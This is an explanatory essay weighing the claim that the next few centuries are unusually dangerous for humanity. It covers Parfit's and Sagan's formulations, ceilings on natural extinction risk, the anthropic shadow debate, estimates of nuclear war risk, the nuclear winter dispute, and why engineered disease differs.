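# Are the next two centuries unusually dangerous for humanity? How to judge the case

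## What the claim says and what would have to be true

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity, or permanently ruins its future, is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held a closely related view, used the phrase "hinge of history" for a period that decides how the rest of human history goes. Either idea could be true without the other, though they are easily confused.

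### How Parfit and Sagan put it

Parfit (1984) made the claim in passing in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave no support for this and moved on to his main subject, a puzzle about people who would never have existed if others had chosen differently.

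Twenty-seven years later, Parfit (2011) briefly expanded on this in *On What Matters*. He wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and pointed to the speed of change since the scientific and technological discoveries of the last two centuries. He expected people to soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they used those powers wisely, he argued, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

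Parfit made the boldest version of the claim in a June 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, a student debating society (Oxford Union, 2015). The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) transcribes the relevant part in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* Parfit now thought it "fairly likely" that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, he said, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, since only humans could then start a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years. Parfit (2017) repeated the thought more soberly in the third volume of *On What Matters*. He wrote that what matters most now is how people respond to risks to humanity's survival, including some they are creating.

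Parfit called the period "most important" in 1984, "most dangerous and decisive" in 2011 and "most critical" in 2015. These are different properties, and he did not explain how he thought they were related. MacAskill complains that Parfit, in his written work, "simply asserts this claim" while discussing something else.

MacAskill allows one exception, from the 2015 talk. Parfit said there that human history might end soon in many ways, the simplest being a really large asteroid, and that people should guard against many of these dangers by settling other parts of space. Once humanity has spread out, he said, the situation will be less critical, and "that's why this is the most dangerous period". If settling several worlds protects humanity from asteroids, later centuries will be safer than this one. But asteroids threatened the Earth just as much in the year 1000, so the argument doesn't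 show that this century is more dangerous than earlier ones, which he also needed to show. Parfit also told the audience that nuclear war, the obvious candidate for a new danger, was probably not one of the ways in which history might end. In 1984 he had written that we can now destroy mankind, and had given the example of a nuclear war that kills everyone.

*Pale Blue Dot* (Sagan, 1994) supplies the missing half. Sagan argued that this is the first time any species on Earth has become a danger to itself through its own voluntary actions, and he supported this with a list of dates. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases that attack the ozone layer, in the 1920s and 1930s, and scientists discovered the damage in 1974. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but nobody understood the global consequences of a large nuclear war until 1983. In both cases roughly forty years passed between the invention and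 the warning, and Sagan thought it likely that other dangers of human making, perhaps worse ones, remained undiscovered. His argument supports the claim that something has changed much better than the asteroid does. It is less useful for judging how large the change is, because the list mixes threats that could conceivably kill everyone with others that probably could not, and Sagan attached no probability to any of them.

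In the famous passage a page later, Sagan imagined a sequence of events that might be familiar on many worlds, in which life forms, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent species discovers science and very quickly builds devices that can alter its world. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come safely through the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation must eventually take to space to escape impacts, so he had two ways out of the danger, restraint and dispersal. Parfit's 2015 argument relied on dispersal alone. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit. That may well be true of Parfit's later statements, but Parfit's 1984 sentence is ten years older than *Pale Blue Dot*.

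The fullest modern defence is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity has never faced a more dangerous period and, he believes, never will. Much like Sagan, he argues that human power has grown exponentially over several centuries and human wisdom has not kept up.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines the notion of extinction in two ways. Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry has to be about premature extinction. And if Homo sapiens slowly evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, that need not be terrible. Greaves therefore means the early end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, wherever it then lives.

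Even in this repaired form, extinction leaves out outcomes that could be about as bad. Greaves mentions a war or pandemic after which a small surviving population never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to rule the whole world permanently. The broader term, existential catastrophe, means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Ord's wording, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a loss is permanent. As Greaves points out, people living under a new world dictatorship could not be certain that it would last, and if it fell after fifty years it might turn out to have been an ordinary catastrophe.

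Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses probability to mean a degree of belief. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it is in fact empty. A figure of 20% for this century is likewise the confidence a reasonable person should have on present evidence, because we have no record of many civilisations from which to calculate a frequency.

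Bostrom also separates risks by origin. Natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, come from causes that humans did not create. Anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war, engineered disease or advanced AI, come from human activity. The two call for different evidence. Humans have lived with natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, which is evidence about how large those risks can be. We have no comparable record for nuclear weapons, which are about eighty years old, or for technologies that do not exist yet.

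Published estimates often concern different events. The philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* cites three together: Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe by 2100, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for a collapse of civilisation by 2100, and a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Rees's figure is the highest, but a collapse from which civilisation recovers within a thousand years is not an existential catastrophe.

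### The premises

Parfit's conclusion, that what matters most now is how people respond to these risks, rests on at least four premises.

1. Existential risk is far higher now than it was for most of human history.
2. If humanity survives the perilous period, the risk will fall a long way and stay down.
3. The future that survival opens is long and worth having.
4. People alive now can change the odds.

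Most people who call the present dangerous have the first premise in mind, but it proves rather little on its own. MacAskill stresses that the danger has to be unusual compared with the future as well as the past. If risk is high today and will be higher in 2300, then 2300 may be the more important date. If risk never comes down, humanity should not expect a long future, and most of the reason for thinking survival so valuable disappears. Thorstad agrees that much depends on the second premise, but doubts that it is true.

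The third premise is partly a matter of ethics, and some people reject it. Greaves notes that some theories of value give little or no weight to happy lives that would never begin, and that others count suffering as so much worse than happiness that an early end would be no great loss. Someone who holds such a view could accept every factual claim Sagan made and still deny that the stakes are enormous. Parfit's thought that humans may be alone in the universe also bears on this premise. It raises the stakes if it is true, but the other premises do not depend on it.

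The fourth matters because a danger that nobody can reduce would be, as MacAskill says, "of historical interest" and no guide to action. Reducing a danger also takes knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the human race but had no way of finding that out. Giving that person resources would have helped the future only by luck.

### Dangerous and decisive are different things

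Parfit joined the adjectives "dangerous" and "decisive" in 2011, but they are worth separating because evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

Suppose astronomers found a threat from deep space with a 20% chance of sterilising the Earth this century, and no technology could change that. The century would be extremely dangerous, and whether there was any later history would depend on what happened in it. But no choice made during the century would affect the outcome, so a philanthropist or a government could do nothing useful with the news.

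Now suppose instead that humanity is certain to survive, and that during this century it will adopt one of two constitutions, either of which will then last for ever. Both are good, but one is a third better than the other. Existential risk is practically zero, since even the worse choice keeps most of what the future could have been. Yet the choice would shape the future more than anything decided in any other century. This is a mild case of value lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers keeps control of the future indefinitely. MacAskill treats lock-in as a separate way a century could be the hinge of history. He associates it mainly with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect it to happen when AI more capable than humans arrives. MacAskill's own measure is influence, the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time.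 On that measure, the second imaginary century could score very highly, while the danger in the first would add nothing to its score.

### Converting between years and centuries

Writers give risks per year, per century or "by 2100", so comparing their estimates requires converting them to the same period. Let r be the per-century risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a century given that humanity reaches the start of it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r. If r stays the same, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

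If we apply Ord's figure of one in six to each century, humanity survives the first with probability 5/6 and both with probability 25/36, so the two-century risk is 11/36, or about 31%. Adding the two risks gives 33%, which is slightly too high because humanity can only die out in the second century if it survived the first. The error grows with the risk. At 60% per century, adding would give an impossible 120%. The equivalent annual chance of survival is the hundredth root of 5/6, or about 0.9982, which makes the annual risk about 0.18%.

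| Risk per century | Risk per year | Risk over two centuries | Chance of surviving ten centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 19% | 35% |
| One in six | 0.18% | 31% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.22% | 36% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.69% | 75% | 0.1% |

The last column shows why the second premise includes the words "a long way". At a steady risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting another ten thousand years is about one in five billion. Cutting the risk to 1% per century raises that chance to 37%, but the chance of lasting a hundred thousand years is still only about one in 23,000, and Parfit was talking about billions of years.

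The conversions can mislead if they use the wrong period. The Oxford conference met in 2008, so its 19% covered 92 years, which corresponds to 20.5% for a full century. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the danger is spread evenly over time, as it might be with a standing arsenal of weapons that could go off in any year. Some dangers may come from a single event, such as the first use of a new technology. If the whole one-in-six risk came from an event certain to happen this century, and the danger vanished afterwards, the two-century risk would also be one in six, and 31% would be nearly double the true figure.

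### Why two centuries

Parfit wrote of "the next few centuries" in 1984, 2011 and 2017, and never specified two. Singer (2021) observes that Parfit meant a period longer than the present century, the time humans might need before they can live independently on other planets. Sagan defined "now" as the few centuries centred on the year in which you read his book, so his window moves with the reader and has no fixed end date. He put the chance that someone dropped at random into the Earth's history would land in that window at less than one in ten million. Given the Earth's 4.5 billion years so far, the window must be shorter than 450 years, with about half of it still ahead.

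Two centuries is therefore a reasonable low interpretation of what both men said, and a convenient length for calculation. Neither predicted that the danger would be over by the 2220s. Thorstad leaves the length of the perilous period open, calling it N, and the total risk depends heavily on it. At one in six per century, the total risk is 42% over three centuries and 60% over five.

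## Measuring the old danger: extinction from natural causes

To say that existential risk is far higher now than it was for most of human history, you need a figure for the old risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humanity has lasted. If natural causes tended to wipe out species like ours every few thousand years, humans would almost certainly not have survived the last 200,000. This argument covers every natural cause at once, including unknown ones. The paper does not add up the chances that each natural hazard kills everybody, because those chances are very uncertain and any list may leave out hazards that nobody has discovered.

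### From survival time to a ceiling

Let m be the chance that natural causes drive humanity extinct in a given year, and assume m is the same every year. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − m)ᵀ. The Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans are about 195,000 years old, so T is roughly 200,000.

If m is 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 1.6 million, so anyone who believes the risk is that high must also believe that our ancestors were extremely lucky. If m is 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, which takes some luck but far less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The per-century risk is 1 − (1 − m)¹⁰⁰, so these ceilings correspond to 0.71% (1 in 140) and 0.11% (1 in 870) per century.

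The answer depends on when you start counting. A fossil from Morocco with a somewhat more primitive skull moves the origin of our species back to about 315,000 years ago. You could also count from when our ancestors split from the Neanderthals, or from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Starting point | Years survived | Per-century ceiling, if survival took one-in-ten luck | Per-century ceiling, if survival took one-in-a-million luck |
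|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The bottom row is the least secure. Our genus has lasted two million years, but several species within it died out in that time. A genus with several living species is less likely to die out than a single species, and our species is now the only one left in the genus.

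"One in ten" is the chance that humanity would survive this long if the risk were exactly at the ceiling. The chance that the true risk is above the ceiling is a different quantity, because it also depends on what you believed beforehand. Suppose someone starts out 99% sure that m is 1 in 14,000 and gives the other 1% to a negligible risk of 1 in 100 million. After learning that humanity has lasted 200,000 years, they should put the chance of the higher risk at about one in 16,000. If the higher figure had been 1 in 87,000, they should still be 91% sure of it. The ceiling of 1 in 14,000 therefore holds for almost any starting belief, while the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 needs support from other evidence.

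The calculation assumes that m never changes, but if the risk rose and fell, it still gives a ceiling on the average. The actual risk could be far below that ceiling, since we would also expect humanity to survive 200,000 years if natural risk were practically zero. There is also some reason to think that modern humans are safer from nature than their ancestors were. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments.

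### Other species and known hazards

Fossils show that *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Among hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk was constant, those medians imply a chance of extinction of about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 14,000 per century, which is close to Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural risk. Our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the purely natural rate may have been lower.

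Extinction rates for mammals in general are similar. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about a 1 in 5,600 chance per century for each species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses nearly the same rate for vertebrates, two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species. Both rates may well be too high. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) argue in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* that the true background rate is substantially below even the customary benchmark of one extinction per million species per year. All of these rates are below the 1 in 870 ceiling. The mammal and vertebrate rates are above the 1 in 8,700 in the table's bottom row, which is another reason not to rely on that row.

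Mass extinctions are much rarer. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years. Including 13 lesser ones, there has been about one every 30 million years, or a chance of about 1 in 300,000 per century.

Older work estimated that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 estimate puts them at once every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this newer rate exceeds their loosest ceiling on the yearly risk of extinction, 1 in 14,000, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly below it. The newer rate is far above their tighter ceiling of 1 in 87,000, and is compatible with it only if most such eruptions leave survivors. If the newer estimate is right, humans have already survived about a dozen of them.

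The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it cut the human population to a few thousand or fewer. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. The eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions are flood basalts, immense outpourings of lava that occur once every 20 to 30 million years.

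Astronomers can now improve on the average rate of asteroid impacts by looking for the asteroids themselves. Objects at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids of that size near the Earth's orbit and about 50 still to find. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) finds that none of the known ones threatens the Earth in the next hundred years. If the missing 50 are no more likely to hit than the rest, the chance of such an impact this century falls to about 1 in 90,000. The risk of extinction is lower still, because a one-kilometre asteroid would probably not kill everyone. Impacts large enough to seriously reduce photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years.

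Beyond a century or two, small errors grow until nobody can say where along its orbit an asteroid will be, but the shape of the orbit stays predictable for longer. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues therefore calculated how close each asteroid's path comes to the Earth's path over the next thousand years. For almost 150 asteroids, the two paths will at some point come within about four times the distance to the Moon. Those asteroids are worth watching, but a collision would also require the asteroid and the Earth to reach the same place at the same moment.

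The large numbers in the news mostly concern smaller objects. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, of which 2,221 have some non-zero chance of impact. In February, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 that measure more than 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026). One of those could destroy a city, which is a good reason to find them but has little bearing on extinction. Comets from the outer solar system remain a gap. Still, a really large asteroid, which Parfit offered in 2015 as the simplest way for history to end, is the natural danger that astronomers have come closest to ruling out for this century.

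### The anthropic shadow

If a supervolcano had killed every human 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count it, so humanity's survival so far might reflect luck instead of a low risk of extinction. This bias is called an observer selection effect, and it arises because only those who survived or came to exist can look at the evidence.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the range of past catastrophes that we could not have observed. In their simplest model, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and only 50 of those would have survivors. Of the 550 planets that still had inhabitants, 50 would have had an eruption. On average, the inhabitants would see a rate of one in eleven instead of one in two, which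 is 5.5 times too low. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us "no confidence" about events that would certainly kill everyone.

They expect the problem to be worst for hazards that scientists measure mainly from traces left on Earth, such as eruptions. Asteroid surveys are largely unaffected, because a telescope can find a dangerous asteroid regardless of whether earlier ones hit Earth.

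Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could undermine their ceiling. They added a step to the model in which a species becomes able to study its own past, and tried four assumptions about how long that takes. In the simplest, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. However low they set that rate, the one-in-ten ceiling moved only from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million ceiling moved even less. This is because, if the risk of extinction were very high, the few species that produced scientists would mostly be those that did so early. With a typical survival time of 1,000 years, those species would look back on about 1,000 years of history, so a long record is still evidence of low risk.

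The ceiling fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Every species that developed science would then have a long past, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is roughly one in 500 million, and they see no reason to assume that a species could be that lucky but could not develop science early. They also point to artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This evidence is suggestive, but it falls far short of showing that science was possible 100,000 years ago.

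Later critics think the correction was unnecessary. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose eruptions occur either in half of all periods or in one period in eleven, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. You are alive after eleven periods and find one eruption in the record. If you take your survival for granted, the record favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. This is the anthropic shadow. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods is 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one, which favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same as if eruptions were harmless.

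Everything then depends on whether we can count our own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on our volcanoes. She can obviously treat our long survival as a sign that the Earth is fairly safe. A human with the same facts knows only one more thing, that he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas cannot see how that would affect an estimate of the rate of eruptions.

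The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same case with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and you survive a shot. Your survival is evidence that you hold the safer gun, so you should keep it for the next round. People who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who swap do so about one time in 1,000. According to the post, the shadow appears only if you compare yourself solely with observers at the same point in their planet's history, which seems arbitrary. It also disappears under the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

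Thomas seems to have the better of this argument, and if he is right, the figures for the ceiling need no correction, even if science always takes 200,000 years. Even if he is wrong, they are still correct to within a factor of two, unless an early start to science was practically impossible.

### How far the ceiling reaches

A total existential risk of 1% this century would be almost nine times the 1 in 870 ceiling, and Ord's estimate of one in six would be about 145 times that ceiling. Because the natural baseline is so low, the present could be unusually dangerous even if the absolute risk is not very high.

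However, the ceiling applies only to extinction, not to a collapse from which the survivors never recover. Hunter-gatherers had no power grids or global food trade to lose, so their survival of Toba is weaker evidence about the risk of such a collapse.

Some dangers are only partly natural. Air travel could spread a new disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The ceiling on natural extinction risk still helps in judging these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone must also accept that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest ceiling.

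Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no help in estimating the risk from dangers that did not exist before 1945. The eighty years since then don't help much either. By the same calculation, even if the risk of extinction were 94% per century, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving those eighty years.

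## Estimating the danger from nuclear war and engineered disease

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That record is short, but it gives a starting estimate of how likely a nuclear war is. You can then multiply that estimate by the chance that such a war would end humanity. For engineered disease the record is practically empty, so the estimate has to start from forecasts.

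### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event when you know only how often it has happened so far. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a 1/83, or 1.2%, chance of nuclear war next year, because there have been none in 81 years.

The rule assumes that, before you looked at the record, you thought every yearly chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. Few people would have thought 90% as plausible as 1%. Statisticians often use another starting assumption, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100% and lowers the estimate to 0.6%. A round 1% lies between the two estimates. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 63% over a century and 87% over two.

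Those totals treat the 1% as fixed, but each further year without a nuclear war would be a reason to lower it. If you update the estimate each year using Laplace's rule, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another m years is 82/(82 + m). The risk is then 55% over a century and 71% over two, compared with 70% and 91% at a fixed 1.2%. The true rate may be much lower than the estimate, and if so, it may stay low for the whole period.

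A bigger problem is that the rule's answer depends on how you describe the event. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have not used them on each other in the 28 years since, so the rule gives a 1/30 (3.3%) chance each year of a nuclear war between them. But such a war can't be more likely than nuclear war in general, for which the rule gives 1.2%. The rule also gives 1.2% for a nuclear war that kills everyone, because that hasn't happened since 1945 either. It is a reasonable starting point only when you know almost nothing.

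### What near misses add

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the officers of a Soviet submarine reportedly argued about whether to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above them. These incidents suggest that the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck.

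To estimate the risk of nuclear war from near misses, you need to know how often they happen and how likely each is to turn into a war. Suppose there have been ten since 1945. The yearly risk would be about 1.2% if each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war, or about 0.12% if the chance was one in a hundred.

Nobody knows which of these is closer. Applying Laplace's rule again gives a 1/12 chance that the next near miss leads to war, and a yearly risk of 1.0%. If there were thirty near misses instead, the chance for each falls to 1/32 and the yearly risk is 1.2%. Tripling the count hardly changes the yearly risk, because every near miss that ended peacefully is also evidence that near misses tend to end peacefully. The estimate therefore depends less on the number of near misses than on how close each one came to war, which people dispute.

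In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. You could count this as a near miss, or as evidence that two nuclear powers can fight and stop before using nuclear weapons.

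### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

An average over 81 years may be a poor guide to the next few decades if conditions have changed. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft, and more than 2,000 were on high alert. The total is far below its Cold War peak, but SIPRI expects the decline to reverse because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

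New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February. On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" and points out that the three countries have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

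In *The 700 Club*, the arms control analyst Lewis (2026) suggests a more modest step, in which each of the three countries would pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, and they can count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspections. But the pledge would not limit warheads, and Lewis offers it mainly to allow more time for talks.

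None of this converts easily into a yearly probability. Someone alarmed by it might double the yearly estimate from 1% to 2%, which would raise the chance of a nuclear war within two centuries from 87% to 98%. The chance of extinction would roughly double, but how much that matters depends on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone.

### From a nuclear war to the end of humanity

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1% and some fixed share of such wars would end humanity, multiplying the two gives the yearly existential risk from nuclear war. Compounding that figure gives the risk over longer periods.

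| Share of nuclear wars that end humanity | Existential risk per century | Existential risk over two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | 18% |

Nuclear war is more likely than not within a century in every row, but the existential risk varies by a factor of almost a thousand. In the second row, that risk is about the same as the tighter ceiling on extinction from all natural causes, 1 in 870 per century. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of another war is still 1% after a war that humanity survives. A large war might well lower that chance, by destroying the arsenals or by frightening the survivors into giving them up.

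If a nuclear war killed people worldwide, the main cause would probably be nuclear winter, since the blasts themselves would not come close to killing everyone. Burning cities would produce soot, and if the fires were intense enough, the soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it would absorb sunlight, warm up and rise further, leaving the ground below dark and cold for years.

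In 2022, researchers combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would then starve. The table shows three of their six scenarios. The last column shows the number of people without food at the end of the second year, assuming that countries stop trading food and feed half of their livestock grain to people.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed by the explosions | Without food |
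|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia. In that war, temperatures over farmland fall by up to 15°C, and the calories from major crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The countries in the model had 6.7 billion people, so between 1.0 and 1.4 billion would still be alive and fed after two years, depending on how many of those killed by the bombs would otherwise have starved. Australia does much better than most countries because its wheat harvest holds up.

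How many people starve depends about as much on human choices as on the amount of soot. In the model, 2.5 billion people starve with 47 million tonnes of soot, but there is enough food for everyone if people eat all the crops now fed to animals, waste nothing and share food equally across the world. That degree of cooperation is hard to imagine after a nuclear war. However, the model leaves out seaweed, greenhouses, hardier crops and other ways of growing food in the cold, some of which people would surely try.

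### The dispute over soot

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split that goes back to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies, including Sagan, have mostly found that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Both sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much soot would reach it.

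The clearest disagreement is about a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two studies of it. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, predicted a global nuclear winter, while a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found much smaller effects. The two groups assumed different kinds of fire and different amounts of soot.

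The Los Alamos study, Reisner and colleagues' *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), simulated the fireball, the spreading fire, and the effect of the soot on the global climate. Critics object that it simulated fires in a suburb instead of a dense city, stopped after 40 minutes, and used dry air. The dry air may matter most, because water condensing in rising moist air releases heat that carries smoke higher. Later modelling found that a relative humidity of about 50% could be enough to push soot into the stratosphere.

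*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by a third team, also modelled the 100-weapon war. According to ZME Science's summary, it found 1 to 1.5°C of global cooling if dense cities burn and little or no effect if only suburbs do. On this evidence, the cooling depends on what the bombs hit, and both earlier groups could be roughly right about the fires they assumed.

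Recent climate models broadly support cooling once soot is high in the atmosphere. In the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, a simulated regional war cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia, and the effects last for about six years. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) put between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot into a Canadian climate model new to this purpose. With the smallest amount, the world was slightly warmer in the first summer before it cooled. Doubling the soot more than tripled the average cooling in years six to fifteen, from 0.2°C to 0.6°C, partly because a larger share of it rose to heights where it lasts for years. So you can't estimate the effects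 of a small war by scaling down those of a large one.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own and did not choose between existing estimates. It lists uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the reaction of food markets, and warns that they accumulate. Its most useful finding here is that a country is more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it, as some earlier studies assumed it would. The review's own scenario for a large war uses 2,000 warheads, whereas the 150-million-tonne famine scenario uses 4,400 on cities alone, more than all the world's countries had deployed in January. A United Nations panel will report on the same questions in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

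Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, since a country that would starve after its own attack cannot credibly threaten to strike first. That is a good reason to check their work, but it doesn't change the correct answers to the questions about moisture and fuel. The dispute also matters less to the risk of extinction than it seems to. Even if the civilian scientists are right about the soot, more than a billion people are still alive in the second year of their worst scenario, so something else would have to go wrong for everyone to die.

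### Why engineered disease is different

Natural selection favors germs that spread, and it never favors a germ for killing everybody. A germ that kills its hosts very quickly has fewer chances to reach new ones, and people who survive it often become immune. Someone designing a germ to cause as much harm as possible would not be limited to traits that help it spread and survive in nature. They might not succeed, but we can't take reassurance about engineered diseases from humanity's 200,000-year record of surviving natural ones.

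The danger depends heavily on how many actors could cause a catastrophe. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has a territory and a population to lose. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the total would be about 0.09% a year. If 10,000 laboratories, groups or individuals had the skill to engineer a catastrophic disease, and each was a hundred times less likely than a nuclear state to cause a catastrophe, the total would be about 1% a year. Threats of retaliation also work badly against people who expect to die or hope not to be found.

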